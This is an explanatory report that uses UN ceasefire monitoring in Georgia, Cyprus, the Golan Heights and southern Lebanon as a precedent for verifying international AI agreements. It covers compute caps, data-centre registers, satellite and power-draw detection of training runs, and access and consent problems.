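# UN ceasefire monitoring technology as a precedent for verifying international AI agreements

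## What do ceasefire monitors do, and what would an AI agreement need checked?

Ceasefire monitors check whether the parties to a conflict keep an agreement to stop fighting. Observers on patrol do most of this work, and in recent decades they have added cameras, drones and satellite images. The United Nations (UN) has sent observers since 1948. On 29 May of that year, according to the UN Truce Supervision Organization's (UNTSO) *Mandate*, the Security Council called for an end to hostilities in Palestine and gave the UN mediator military observers to help supervise the truce. They became UNTSO, the first UN peacekeeping mission, whose observers still work in the Middle East.

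States that agreed to restrict how companies and governments build powerful AI systems would face a similar problem of trust, because each would want to know that the others were complying. No international AI agreement with verification appears to be in force as of December 2026. Researchers who study how one might work have looked mostly to nuclear and chemical treaties. UN ceasefire missions are a less familiar precedent, and most of the connections between them and AI are inferred.

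### One ceasefire, from text to finding

Abkhazia is a region on Georgia's Black Sea coast whose leaders went to war with the Georgian government in 1992. The two sides signed a ceasefire in Moscow on 14 May 1994, and Georgia's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the Security Council (Chkheidze, 1994, *Letter dated 17 May 1994 from the Permanent Representative of Georgia*). The agreement marked out two types of zone on a map. Neither side could keep armed forces or heavy military equipment in a central security zone. The restricted-weapons zone on either side of it banned only heavy equipment, defined as all tanks, all armoured transport vehicles, and artillery and mortars above a set calibre. UN observers monitored withdrawn equipment in designated storage areas. A peacekeeping force from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), an association of former Soviet republics, would supervise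 the zones, and Russia supplied its troops.

The UN already had a small mission there, the UN Observer Mission in Georgia (UNOMIG). The UN Security Council (1994) widened its mandate in July to include verifying that troops and heavy weapons stayed out of the zones, monitoring the storage areas and watching the CIS force. According to UN Peacekeeping's *Georgia*, the mission was allowed up to 136 military observers, who patrolled daily on the ground from three bases and regularly by helicopter, though security fears kept them out of the upper Kodori Valley for long periods.

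Much of the work was routine checking of claims. The UN's *Report of the Secretary-General on the situation in Abkhazia, Georgia* (2008) gives several examples from that spring. Observers saw two Georgian fighter jets over the Abkhaz side of the zone and issued a violation report. Abkhaz authorities alleged a Georgian military build-up, but the mission patrolled the area extensively and found no sign of a substantial increase. When Russia reinforced the CIS force, the force's commander declared a battalion of 525 men. What the observers saw inside the zone fitted that declaration, but they could not check outside their area of responsibility.

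A harder case began on 20 April 2008, when the Abkhaz side told the mission that an Abkhaz L-39 jet had shot down a Georgian surveillance drone over Abkhaz-held territory. Georgia first denied having flown a drone that day, then admitted the loss and blamed a Russian aircraft. The mission offered to convene the Joint Fact-Finding Group, in which the two sides had examined alleged violations with the CIS force and the UN since 2000. Georgia declined and the Abkhaz side did not answer, so the observers investigated on their own authority.

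Their team included two radar controllers, a fighter pilot and an imagery specialist. Villagers described a jet over the sea and two loud bangs, but the best evidence came from Georgia, which handed over footage from the drone's camera and showed the team a radar recording. (Civil.ge's *Tbilisi, Sokhumi Urged to Renew Talks* reported Abkhaz opposition to an earlier proposal to give the mission its own drones and artillery radar for a post in the Kodori area.) Because Georgia was an interested party, UNOMIG put much of its effort into establishing whether the recordings were genuine. The drone's heading was 150 degrees when calculated from the video and 144 degrees on the radar. The radar tracks had the small irregularities of real flight. After the two aircraft came close together, the system had also given the jet the drone's track number, a mistake that simulated tracks do not contain.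 However, the drone's operator could not prove that the date on the video was correct.

The footage showed a twin-finned jet, either a MiG-29 or a Su-27. Abkhazia had neither, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N.: Russia shot down spy plane* (2008). Radar showed the jet turning north afterwards and flying into Russian airspace. The team concluded that, without compelling evidence to the contrary, the jet belonged to the Russian air force, though they could not say where it had taken off. They also found that Georgia had breached the ceasefire by sending a military surveillance drone over the zone, however legitimate the purpose seemed to its government.

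The Security Council took up the incident on 23 April and again on 30 May. Georgia requested the second meeting to discuss the mission's findings, according to Security Council Report's *Georgia* (2008). Russia's defence ministry rejected the findings. Georgia announced that it had suspended its drone flights but would resume them if it saw a threat, as Civil.ge's *UN Observers on Polling Day Abkhaz Shooting* reported. The observers had no power to penalise anyone, and in August Georgia and Russia went to war.

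### Monitoring, verification and attribution

People who work on ceasefires use "monitoring" and "verification" loosely. The UN's guidance on mediating ceasefires (2022) acknowledges that there are no set definitions and urges the parties to agree on their own. *Enabling Peace* (Kemp, 2026), a Geneva Centre for Security Policy paper on a possible ceasefire in Ukraine, cites that guidance for a distinction between the two that carries over well to AI. Monitoring means observing compliance, by eye or with technical means, and gathering information about it on site or from a distance. Verification means assessing whether a party has complied with a specific provision. For example, an observer who logs two jets overhead is monitoring, while deciding whether their flight broke the first paragraph of the Moscow agreement is verification.

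Attribution, or establishing which party was responsible, can take far longer than detection. The mission in Georgia knew within hours that somebody had shot down a drone, but needed about five weeks to conclude who had done it. Under the UN guidance, attribution calls for an investigation with technical or forensic expertise and its own terms of reference.

Monitoring and verification usually go together, but they need not. Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham (2021), in *Ceasefire monitoring*, give the Philippines as a case of monitoring without verification and Northern Ireland as a case of verification without monitoring. Monitoring tends to need many people, whereas a small team with the right expertise can sometimes verify. Buchanan and colleagues also say that monitors only observe and report, while an oversight body decides whether an incident counts as a violation. The generic model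 in the UN guidance has local teams, regional committees and a principal committee, with a political body above them, and a dispute moves up only if the level below cannot settle it. In Georgia, by contrast, the observers themselves declared violations. Anyone drafting an AI agreement would also have to decide who judges violations.

### Why the observers are allowed in

Observer missions depend on consent, the continuing agreement of the parties to let monitors enter and work. In Georgia the parties limited that consent from the start. The 1994 agreement let observers move outside the security zone only in ways the parties had agreed. A UN mission also needs a mandate, normally from the Security Council, that sets out its tasks. A status-of-forces agreement with the host government settles the legal position of its staff, including their immunities and freedom to travel.

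The UN Charter gives the Security Council its powers. Chapter VI lets the Council investigate disputes and recommend peaceful settlements. Lawyers usually place consensual observer missions under this chapter, although the Charter never mentions peacekeeping. Chapter VII lets the Council respond to threats to international peace by imposing sanctions or authorising force, whether or not the target agrees. Many modern missions have both the host's consent and Chapter VII authority to use force for particular tasks. An AI treaty would be consensual, because states would choose to join it and inspectors would have the access those states had accepted.

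### Three model rules for AI

Developers train a large AI model by having computers process huge quantities of data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs are good enough. This whole computation is called a training run, and it does not include later use of the finished model. It runs on AI chips, specialised processors that perform very large numbers of calculations in parallel. Data centres house thousands of these chips and supply them with power, cooling and fast connections to one another. The amount of calculation a run uses is called compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

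Three simple rules can represent the many that states might negotiate: a cap on the compute used in any single training run, a register of large data centres, and a requirement to test models before release. The *Summary* (2026) of a longer paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, sets similar goals, which are to track where AI chips are, verify that they are not doing large-scale training, and certify evaluations of models. All three rules concern data centres or the models they produce. Rules on AI inside weapons and other mobile devices would face severe political obstacles, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

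A breach of the compute cap is a run that uses more operations than the agreement permits. The total is a product of four quantities:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed in actual use × time

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that peak. Together they would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, and a single run using all of them would pass a cap of 10^25 operations on its twenty-ninth day. Nothing about the building would change that day, so a monitor would need to know how many chips were working, how hard, for how long, and whether they were all working on one model. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists the likely evidence for a related rule, under which the United States and China would declare large runs in advance: chip inventories, the way the chips are connected,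 their utilisation, network traffic and the training workload. A cheat could split a run across several firms or countries. More efficient training methods might also let a developer stay under the cap and still obtain the kind of model it was meant to prevent.

An operator would violate the register's rules by leaving a site off the list or by giving false details, such as declaring too few chips. Inspectors can check an entry by visiting the site and comparing the chips there with purchase records. To find an undeclared site, they have to search everywhere else, using electricity data, chip export records or satellite images. The observers in Georgia had a similar problem on a smaller scale, because they could compare the Russian battalion's declared strength only with what they saw inside the zone. The parties would also need a size threshold for registration, which would tempt some operators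 to build several sites just below it.

The testing rule can fail in more ways. A developer might skip the tests, release a model that failed them, or test one version and release another. A monitor could look for dated test records and run some of the tests again. To catch a substitution, the monitor could check whether the version that passed and the version on sale have the same digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file. Even a trivial update changes the fingerprint, so the agreement would have to define how much change requires a new test. It would also have to define release, since a company that uses a powerful model only for its own work has arguably released nothing. A model may also pass because the test was too weak to show that it is unsafe.

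### Ceasefires and AI agreements compared

| | Ceasefire | AI agreement on the three model rules |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Fighting, and where troops and weapons may be | Large training runs, undeclared data centres, untested releases |
| Who owns the thing limited | Armies and armed groups | Mostly private companies |
| How visible a breach is | Often seen or heard, though its author may be unclear | The building is visible; what its chips are doing is not |
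| How fast it does harm | At once | Probably later, and perhaps irreversibly |
| How many parties matter | Usually a few, with outside backers | A few leading states, and others that host chips |

Ownership is perhaps the largest practical difference. An observer who finds a tank in the wrong place complains to the army that put it there. Under an AI agreement, as Daley points out, states would make the commitment, but laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers would carry out much of it, and each has its own secrets to protect. AI equipment is also dual-use, meaning it has both permitted and prohibited uses. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, contrast the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. A tank inside the security zone resembles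 sarin in that it is a violation whatever its crew intends, and an observer with binoculars can confirm it.

Monitors of an AI agreement may also have time to respond that ceasefire observers rarely have. Shelling kills people immediately, and the other side may fire back before any observer arrives, whereas a prohibited training run may harm nobody for weeks or months. Monitors lose that advantage if they learn of the run too late. Daley argues that once a developer has trained a model and copied it, detection still informs other states but comes too late to warn them.

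A state can matter to an agreement without signing it. Only two parties signed the Moscow agreement, but Russia helped to broker talks, manned the peacekeeping force and, the UN found, shot down the drone. Roles could also overlap under an AI agreement, because the states with the most to declare would have much of the expertise needed to check declarations.

Published work on AI verification rarely looks at cases like ceasefire monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues drew on 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) took lessons from the nuclear and chemical inspectorates and from the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection process and failed to detect a secret Soviet programme. Daley compares AI with nuclear tests and biotechnology. Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison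 with ceasefire monitoring, although a web search is only weak evidence of that.

Ceasefires are arguably a useful precedent because states have almost stopped making new agreements with independent verification. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, counts 17 new agreements of this kind in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Buchanan and colleagues count more than 2,200 ceasefires reported in civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020, though their broad definition includes many that nobody monitored.

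Ceasefire specialists have come closest to this subject when discussing cyber attacks. Kemp considers whether Russia and Ukraine should agree to stop their cyber attacks, and concludes that such a promise would be very easy to break and very hard to monitor, and that it probably belongs outside the main ceasefire agreement. Large AI training runs look easier to monitor in one respect, because they need buildings, thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

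## What can remote sensors detect without entering a site?

Remote sensing means gathering information from a distance, with tools such as satellites, drones, cameras, radar, or instruments that pick up sound and ground vibration. Ceasefire monitors rely on it where patrols cannot go or stay. Under an AI agreement, monitors would need it to find data centres and estimate their size before any inspector arrived. Remote sensors do both fairly well when a site is large, but they reveal much less about what the site is used for.

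### Sensors in a ceasefire

Grand-Clément (2022) reviewed more than 60 ceasefire agreements and interviewed 46 people for *Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification*, a UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) survey that identified 18 useful technologies. Fifteen collect data, and the other three help people analyse or share it. The main sensors differ a good deal in what they detect and what stops them working.

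| Sensor | What it can detect | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite cameras | Changes over time in buildings, roads and heavy equipment | Cloud, tree cover, predictable passes, the cost of sharp images |
| Drones | Exchanges of fire, weapons and changes in their position | Bad weather, jamming, gunfire; small rotary models fly for only 20 to 30 minutes |
| Fixed cameras | Movement at a known trouble spot | Narrow field of view, bad weather, foliage, power supply, gunfire |
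| Radar | Moving and stationary objects and their speed, day or night, in any weather | Needs a clear line of sight and a trained operator; other radio signals interfere |
| Acoustic sensors | Artillery and other gunfire, and where it came from | Pick up every other sound too; need constant power; easy to remove |
| Infrasound sensors | Explosions 25 to 40 km away, in prototypes | Snow, rain, and cold below −12 °C |
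| Seismic sensors | Vibrations from tanks and sometimes from people on foot | Type of ground; light movements may not register |

Satellites follow fixed orbits, so each one photographs a given place at a predictable time of day. A party that knows the timetable can bring out a gun once the satellite has passed. Larger groups of small satellites should shorten the gaps between passes, and radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Unlike secret images, commercial ones are available to anybody who doubts a finding and wants to check it.

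Interpreting sensor data is often harder than collecting it. Somebody has to separate artillery from other noises on an acoustic recording, which is one reason the international monitoring mission in Ukraine made little use of acoustic sensors. The hardware can be cheap. *Keeping watch* (Dorn, 2011), a book on technology in UN peace operations, priced an acoustic or seismic sensor at about $300, and a ground radar that can detect a person more than 5 km away at $20,000 or more. Those prices excluded transmission, analysis and operators.

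Because every sensor has gaps, Kemp proposes layering them along a possible ceasefire line of more than 1,000 km in Ukraine. Drones that can stay airborne for 20 hours would monitor the areas behind the front from which heavy weapons should have been withdrawn. Cameras on masts or tethered balloons would cover crossings and important infrastructure, while patrols would carry small drones with a range of about 5 km. A network of seismic and infrasound stations could detect explosions across the whole zone, including places without camera coverage. Coastal radar and buoys would provide similar monitoring at sea. Sensors around a weapons store would raise an alarm if anything moved in or out.

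An alarm of that kind shows that a gun has left the store, but somebody still has to ask whether its owner had permission to move it. Kemp therefore wants human monitors alongside the equipment to analyse the data, talk to residents and negotiate with commanders. Grand-Clément likewise concludes that technology suits monitoring better than verification. The survey also finds that most sensors work better on large activities in the open than on small or private ones, a limit that matters even more for computing.

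### Six cameras in Nicosia

UN troops have served in Cyprus since 1964, and since the 1974 war they have watched a buffer zone between Greek Cypriot and Turkish forces. The zone runs 180 km across the island and ranges in width from up to 7 km in the countryside to about 3 metres in central Nicosia. For decades soldiers watched it mainly from permanently staffed observation posts. According to *Electronic Eyes on the Green Line* (Dorn, 2013), the force still had 17 of these posts when the Security Council cut its strength by about 30 per cent in 2004–05, and only two afterwards. The force compensated by increasing daily patrols from about 50 to 200, and its commander planned to put cameras at the worst trouble spots.

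A plan from early 2004 called for 16 cameras at ten flashpoints. In February 2008 contractors installed six, covering 1.5 km of the line in central Nicosia. Each camera could turn, tilt and zoom, and a motion sensor highlighted movement for a duty officer watching a screen in the sector's operations centre. An officer who spotted a violation telephoned the liaison officer of the side responsible, and a response force stood by for serious cases.

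Dorn estimates that a permanently staffed post cost about $171,500 a year in pay, food and equipment. A camera cost $15,000 to buy and install, and about $160 a year to maintain. The camera figures leave out the cost of the soldiers who watched the screen and the patrols that responded. The cameras covered less than 1 per cent of the line, so patrols took over most of the old posts' work.

The evidence that the cameras worked comes from individual incidents. At one spot beside the Turkish line, Turkish forces had posted more soldiers than they had agreed to and denied doing so. The UN showed them video of a violation on 18 February 2008, and the practice stopped. Near a Greek Cypriot post, the duty officer saw on camera that National Guard soldiers, some with rifles, were inside the buffer zone, and complained by telephone. They left only when a UN liaison officer went to the scene. Their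 commander later accepted that a soldier had gone out of bounds and explained that he had been investigating noise from unannounced Turkish construction, a reason the camera could not have shown.

Dorn gives no count of violations at the camera sites before and after 2008. A UN warrant officer told him that violations near the Greek Cypriot post had "decreased dramatically", but also that the UN had previously observed violations only when a patrol came across one, so nobody really knew the earlier rate.

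The equipment was also unreliable. Lightning disabled one camera, and the contractor took more than 100 days to repair it. A tree's foliage disrupted the microwave signal from another post, and the UN could not trim the tree because it formed part of the Turkish ceasefire line. Two of the six cameras showed almost nothing at night.

Local commanders from both sides visited the operations centre to see the system. Neither side opposed it, but they would not let the UN film behind their lines. Dorn doubts that they would have accepted cameras at all in the 1970s and 1980s, when soldiers were still shooting across the zone.

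Both sides have since built much larger systems of their own, despite the presence of a neutral monitor. By mid-2024 Greek Cypriots had cameras at 79 places along the buffer zone and Turkish forces had them at 110, according to figures from the UN Secretary-General in Cyprus Mail's *Miscalculation in buffer zone matter of time* (2024). The mission protested and urged both sides to remove the new installations. The Greek Cypriot system now runs 24 hours a day, according to officials quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus upgrades Green Line surveillance amid recurring buffer zone incidents* (2026).

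### Finding data centres from outside

Large data centres are good targets for satellites because they stay in one place and give off a lot of heat. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, and its computing capacity from its power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group makes these estimates by combining commercial satellite images with building permits and company disclosures. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, an online directory, covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses similar images to follow construction at the largest sites.

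*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI had catalogued held 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although Epoch AI had looked only for large facilities. The paper puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts (MW), roughly enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A 10 MW site fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which very few buildings that small have. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW site fits inside a 12-metre container.

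The 10 MW figure rests on a single test. The researcher Joshua Clymer built an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a very small number, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But nobody in the test was trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with active concealment, monitors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

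Scher and Thiergart (2025) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may not distinguish them from other industrial buildings. Infrared images can show whether a site is in use, because chips that run constantly may keep its temperature within a narrow range all day. The satellite company SatVu says its thermal images capture activity by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to DataCentreNews UK.

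Some large sites burn gas to generate their own electricity, and satellites can detect the exhaust. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) describes measurements of the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The NASA instrument scans the contiguous United States every hour, but each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 km. The plant is about 1.5 km from the data centre, so an analyst would need other evidence to connect the two.

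Electricity records can also help locate data centres, if the utility cooperates. A data centre draws a high load that hardly changes between day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do the same, and US officials have identified 137 of these mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A data centre with its own gas plant might not appear in grid records.

Inspectors can check the total against chip sales. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips have a known corporate owner. They expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A large gap between the number of chips a company has bought and the number at its declared sites would give inspectors a reason to ask questions, though knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is.

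### How much could a 10 MW site compute?

An estimate of a site's power leads to an estimate of its computation in two steps. Suppose that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the servers, networking and cooling:

number of chips = 10,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 7,100

Give each chip the same peak speed and 40 per cent utilisation as in the earlier compute-cap example, and run it for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

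compute = 7,100 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations

The power figure is reasonable for current hardware. Colossus 2 had about 770,000 chips on nearly 1,000 MW in July 2026, or 1.3 kW each. The speed figure of 10^15 operations a second is out of date. It is about the peak of an H100 using 16-bit numbers, and newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that site's capacity at the equivalent of 199,000 H100s on 237 MW in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 times as much computing per watt.

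| Assumption changed | Chips, or H100-equivalents, on 10 MW | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,100 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| 1 kW per chip, as Koopmanschap and Barten assume | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Google Omaha's ratio in 2026 | 8,400 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Google Omaha's projected ratio in 2028 | 22,900 | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| 20 per cent of peak speed instead of 40 | 7,100 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| A full year instead of 90 days | 7,100 | 9.0 × 10^25 |

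The Omaha figures count only the power that reaches the computers, so a site that drew 10 MW in total would hold somewhat less computing capacity than those rows suggest. An agreement would also have to define which operations it counts, because a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. The A100, an older Nvidia chip, peaks at 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers.

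These answers all lie within a factor of about eight of each other, which is close enough to judge where satellites would be useful. Koopmanschap and Barten list caps on training compute from four proposed agreements, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. On the original assumptions, a developer would need about 450 MW to complete a run of 10^27 operations in 90 days, or about 110 MW to complete it in a year. Satellites can find sites of that size. A run of 10^24 operations would need only about 0.45 MW for 90 days, or some 320 chips, which would fit in a few containers. A 10 MW site would exceed the 10^24 cap in about four days.

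Remote sensing could therefore help verify a high cap much better than a low one. Monitoring would also get harder over time, because more efficient training methods would force the cap down and better chips would let a smaller building reach any given cap.

### What electricity reveals about use

Close measurements of power draw can show what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 openly available language models, or handled one of 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference (the use of a finished model) and other work. It was correct 97 per cent of the time on models that were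 not in its training data.

Training stands out mainly because the chip's power drops briefly during the optimiser update, the part of each step in which the chip changes the model's weights. The drop probably happens because memory speed limits how fast the update can run.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained without examples of it. For three of the four, the classifier still identified at least 99 per cent of the recordings as training. The other disguise mixed small updates to part of the model into long stretches of ordinary use. This reduced detection to between 48 and 88 per cent, but adding a rule to detect the brief drop in power raised it to at least 98 per cent.

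This experiment required attaching a probe to the hardware, so it was not remote sensing in the usual sense. It also involved one chip, whereas a large training run uses thousands. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a single meter on a whole facility's power supply could detect training. In a typical large run, all the chips calculate together and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with it. The researchers used a method from sonar to follow this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, using only two readings a second.

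An operator could blur the rhythm by making some steps much longer than others. The strongest version of this hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale tests on a real chip, training this way also took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

These numbers are encouraging, but they come from a simulated data centre, and nobody has yet reproduced them at a real one. Other machinery with a similar pattern of power use would trigger a false alarm. Such a meter could perhaps sit where the electricity supply enters the site, so inspectors might not have to go near the chips, but the operator or the utility would still have to let them install it. Ordinary electricity bills could not replace the meter, because they average consumption over far longer periods.

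Power draw is a poor measure of exactly how much computation has taken place, because an operator can change the energy each operation needs, for example by using a different number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that in the worst case a power reading could not rule out hidden work greater than the machine's entire declared capacity.

Remote sensors mostly can't detect the purpose of a computation. Because chips are dual-use, a harmless model and a dangerous one could produce the same power draw and the same one-second rhythm. It may also be unclear who is using a site, because AI companies rent much of their capacity from cloud providers, sometimes under secret arrangements. Epoch AI says in 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* that even after a perfect analysis of a site, researchers "may still be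 in the dark about who uses it".

Remote sensing would help more with the register of large data centres than with the other two model rules. For the compute cap, it could set a rough upper limit on how much computing a site might have done. It could do almost nothing for the testing rule, because skipping a safety test leaves no trace outside the building. Enforcing that rule would require checks on site or in the hardware.

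### Rules against hiding from satellites

States can photograph one another's data centres from orbit without permission, but the state being photographed can make the pictures less useful by building underground, roofing over the cooling equipment or interfering with the satellite. American and Soviet negotiators faced the same problem with missiles. Their treaties protected "national technical means", each state's own satellites and other intelligence tools for checking on the other. The protection consisted of a non-interference clause, which forbade the parties to obstruct these tools, and a ban on concealing whatever the treaty limited. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 contained both, and added that neither side had to change its existing construction practices.

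The Uppsala dataset of arms control agreements contains ten non-interference clauses and seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that all of them are in bilateral treaties, and they suggest that a multilateral AI treaty protecting national technical means would be new. However, such a treaty might have some precedent, and the dataset may not capture every example, because the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, are both multilateral and forbid interference with national technical means.

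A clause like this is easier to agree on when both sides have satellites and both have something to hide. In a larger group, states without satellites would be agreeing to be observed without being able to observe the others. Supporters of a UN satellite agency hoped to fill this gap. Commercial satellite images now narrow it, at least for large sites.

The drafters would also have to decide what counts as concealment. A company might enclose its cooling equipment just to reduce noise, but analysts would still lose the best outside clue to the site's power. A proviso like the one in the 1972 treaty would protect companies that already build this way, but a state could exploit it by making enclosed equipment standard before signing.

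Ceasefire practice is a weak precedent for these clauses because it often treats surveillance by the parties as a hostile act. Grand-Clément lists reconnaissance among the activities that ceasefire agreements commonly prohibit. The observers in Georgia counted the drone flight itself as a breach, and the mission in Cyprus still objects to the parties' cameras. Under the Soviet-American treaties, by contrast, each side accepted that the other would watch it.

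## How do UN monitors gain access, and what happens when consent is withdrawn?

A mission's mandate and its agreement with the host government entitle it to access, but in practice soldiers, officials and landowners decide whether a patrol gets through. The parties may never grant access to certain places, may grant it and then obstruct it, or may withdraw their consent. UN missions on the Golan Heights, in southern Lebanon and between Ethiopia and Eritrea have collectively faced all three problems.

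### The Golan Heights: counting by appointment

Israel captured most of the Golan Heights, a plateau in south-western Syria, in 1967. After another war in 1973, Israel and Syria signed a disengagement agreement, which the UN Disengagement Observer Force (UNDOF) has supervised since 1974. The agreement created a buffer zone, called the area of separation, where UNDOF is the only military force allowed. On either side is an area of limitation, where each army may keep a limited number of troops and weapons. The limits apply in bands up to 25 km deep and are strictest nearest the buffer zone.

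Observers can check the buffer zone by looking, because any Israeli or Syrian soldier inside it is a violation, but to check numerical limits they have to enter military positions and count. Every two weeks, unarmed observers inspected positions in both areas of limitation with liaison officers from the army concerned. Both armies kept some positions closed, which the Secretary-General's reports noted year after year. The observers could count the tanks in the open positions but could not confirm that an army was within its overall limit, because the closed positions might have held more.

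The inspections stopped when the Syrian government fell on 8 December 2024. In a report on the Golan a year later, the United Nations (2025) said that neither side had facilitated them since. By November 2025 Israeli forces had ten positions on the Syrian side, eight of them inside the buffer zone. They had also installed 19 swing gates there, and some of their roadblocks prevented UN patrols. Anadolu's *Syria’s Quneitra governor urges UN force to document Israeli violations* cites a later UN report that put the number of positions at 11 in August 2026.

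UNDOF could still learn a good deal without inspections. Its observers kept 11 fixed posts, and its troops carried out several hundred patrols a month. They documented the new Israeli positions and reported air-defence, artillery and rocket systems that the agreement does not permit in the Israeli area of limitation. But they could not count what either army kept inside its positions. Israel and Syria both say they remain committed to the agreement. In effect, they have withdrawn consent for inspections while letting the mission continue.

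### Southern Lebanon: private property and closed roads

The UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) dates from 1978. Since the 2006 war between Israel and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, it has monitored compliance with Security Council resolution 1701, which ended the fighting. It operates mainly between the Litani River and the Blue Line, the UN's line marking Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000. The resolution bars all weapons from this area except those of the Lebanese state and UNIFIL.

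UNIFIL is formally allowed to go anywhere in its area of operations. But in June 2026 a tank crew aimed its gun at a UNIFIL vehicle, and soldiers made the convoy turn back and take another route. The UN responded that peacekeepers must have unrestricted freedom of movement because they work on behalf of the Security Council, as UN Geneva (2026) reported.

Private ownership has also limited UNIFIL's access in Lebanon. According to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 1701 (2006)* (2023), UNIFIL carried out 6,193 patrols a month by vehicle, on foot and by air in the spring of 2023. It used aircraft to observe places where ground patrols had limited access, including private property. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, argues that the Lebanese authorities have used the phrases "private roads" and "private property" as pretexts since 2012 to keep peacekeepers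 out of much of the south.

Some of the places UNIFIL most wanted to see belonged, at least officially, to civilians. It had counted 18 shipping containers and six watchtowers along the Blue Line, many with signs for an environmental organisation called Green Without Borders. Seven of the container sites had cameras. Lebanon told the UN that the organisation was legally registered and that its containers did not prevent UNIFIL from doing its work. UNIFIL repeatedly asked the Lebanese army for access, but did not get full access to the organisation's sites, to tunnels crossing the Blue Line or to four unauthorised firing ranges. In April 2023, 17 masked men stopped a patrol near the village of Mays al-Jabal, hit its leader on the head and attacked the vehicle with an axe.

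Monitors whose access is blocked can still learn a lot from outside. At one of the closed firing ranges, peacekeepers saw weapons other than hunting guns on eight occasions. When militants fired rockets into Israel on 6 April 2023, UNIFIL detected 24 of them and, with the Lebanese army, found the launch sites and several rockets that had failed to fire. UNIFIL reached all the relevant launch and impact sites except those near one village. But it could not determine what was in the tunnels or on the other closed sites.

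Instruments kept working during the war that began in March 2026, when travel was far more dangerous and seven peacekeepers died in the fighting. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 1701 (2006)* (2026) reports that UNIFIL's radars detected 52,514 trajectories going north and 6,929 going south between 21 February and 20 June. These counts do not measure each side's total fire, because a single trajectory may represent several projectiles and the radars cannot detect missiles dropped from aircraft, tank rounds or portable anti-tank missiles.

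UNIFIL's mandate is due to end on 31 December 2026, although Lebanon, its host, still wants the force there. In August 2025 the Security Council voted unanimously to extend the mandate one last time and gave the force a year after it ends to withdraw (United Nations, 2025). *UNIFIL preparing to leave south Lebanon with still no plan* (Naharnet, 2026), an Associated Press report, says the Council was bowing to American and Israeli demands. Israel calls the mission a failure because Hezbollah built up its forces while UNIFIL was there. UNIFIL's commander replies that his mandate was to support the Lebanese army, not to disarm Hezbollah.

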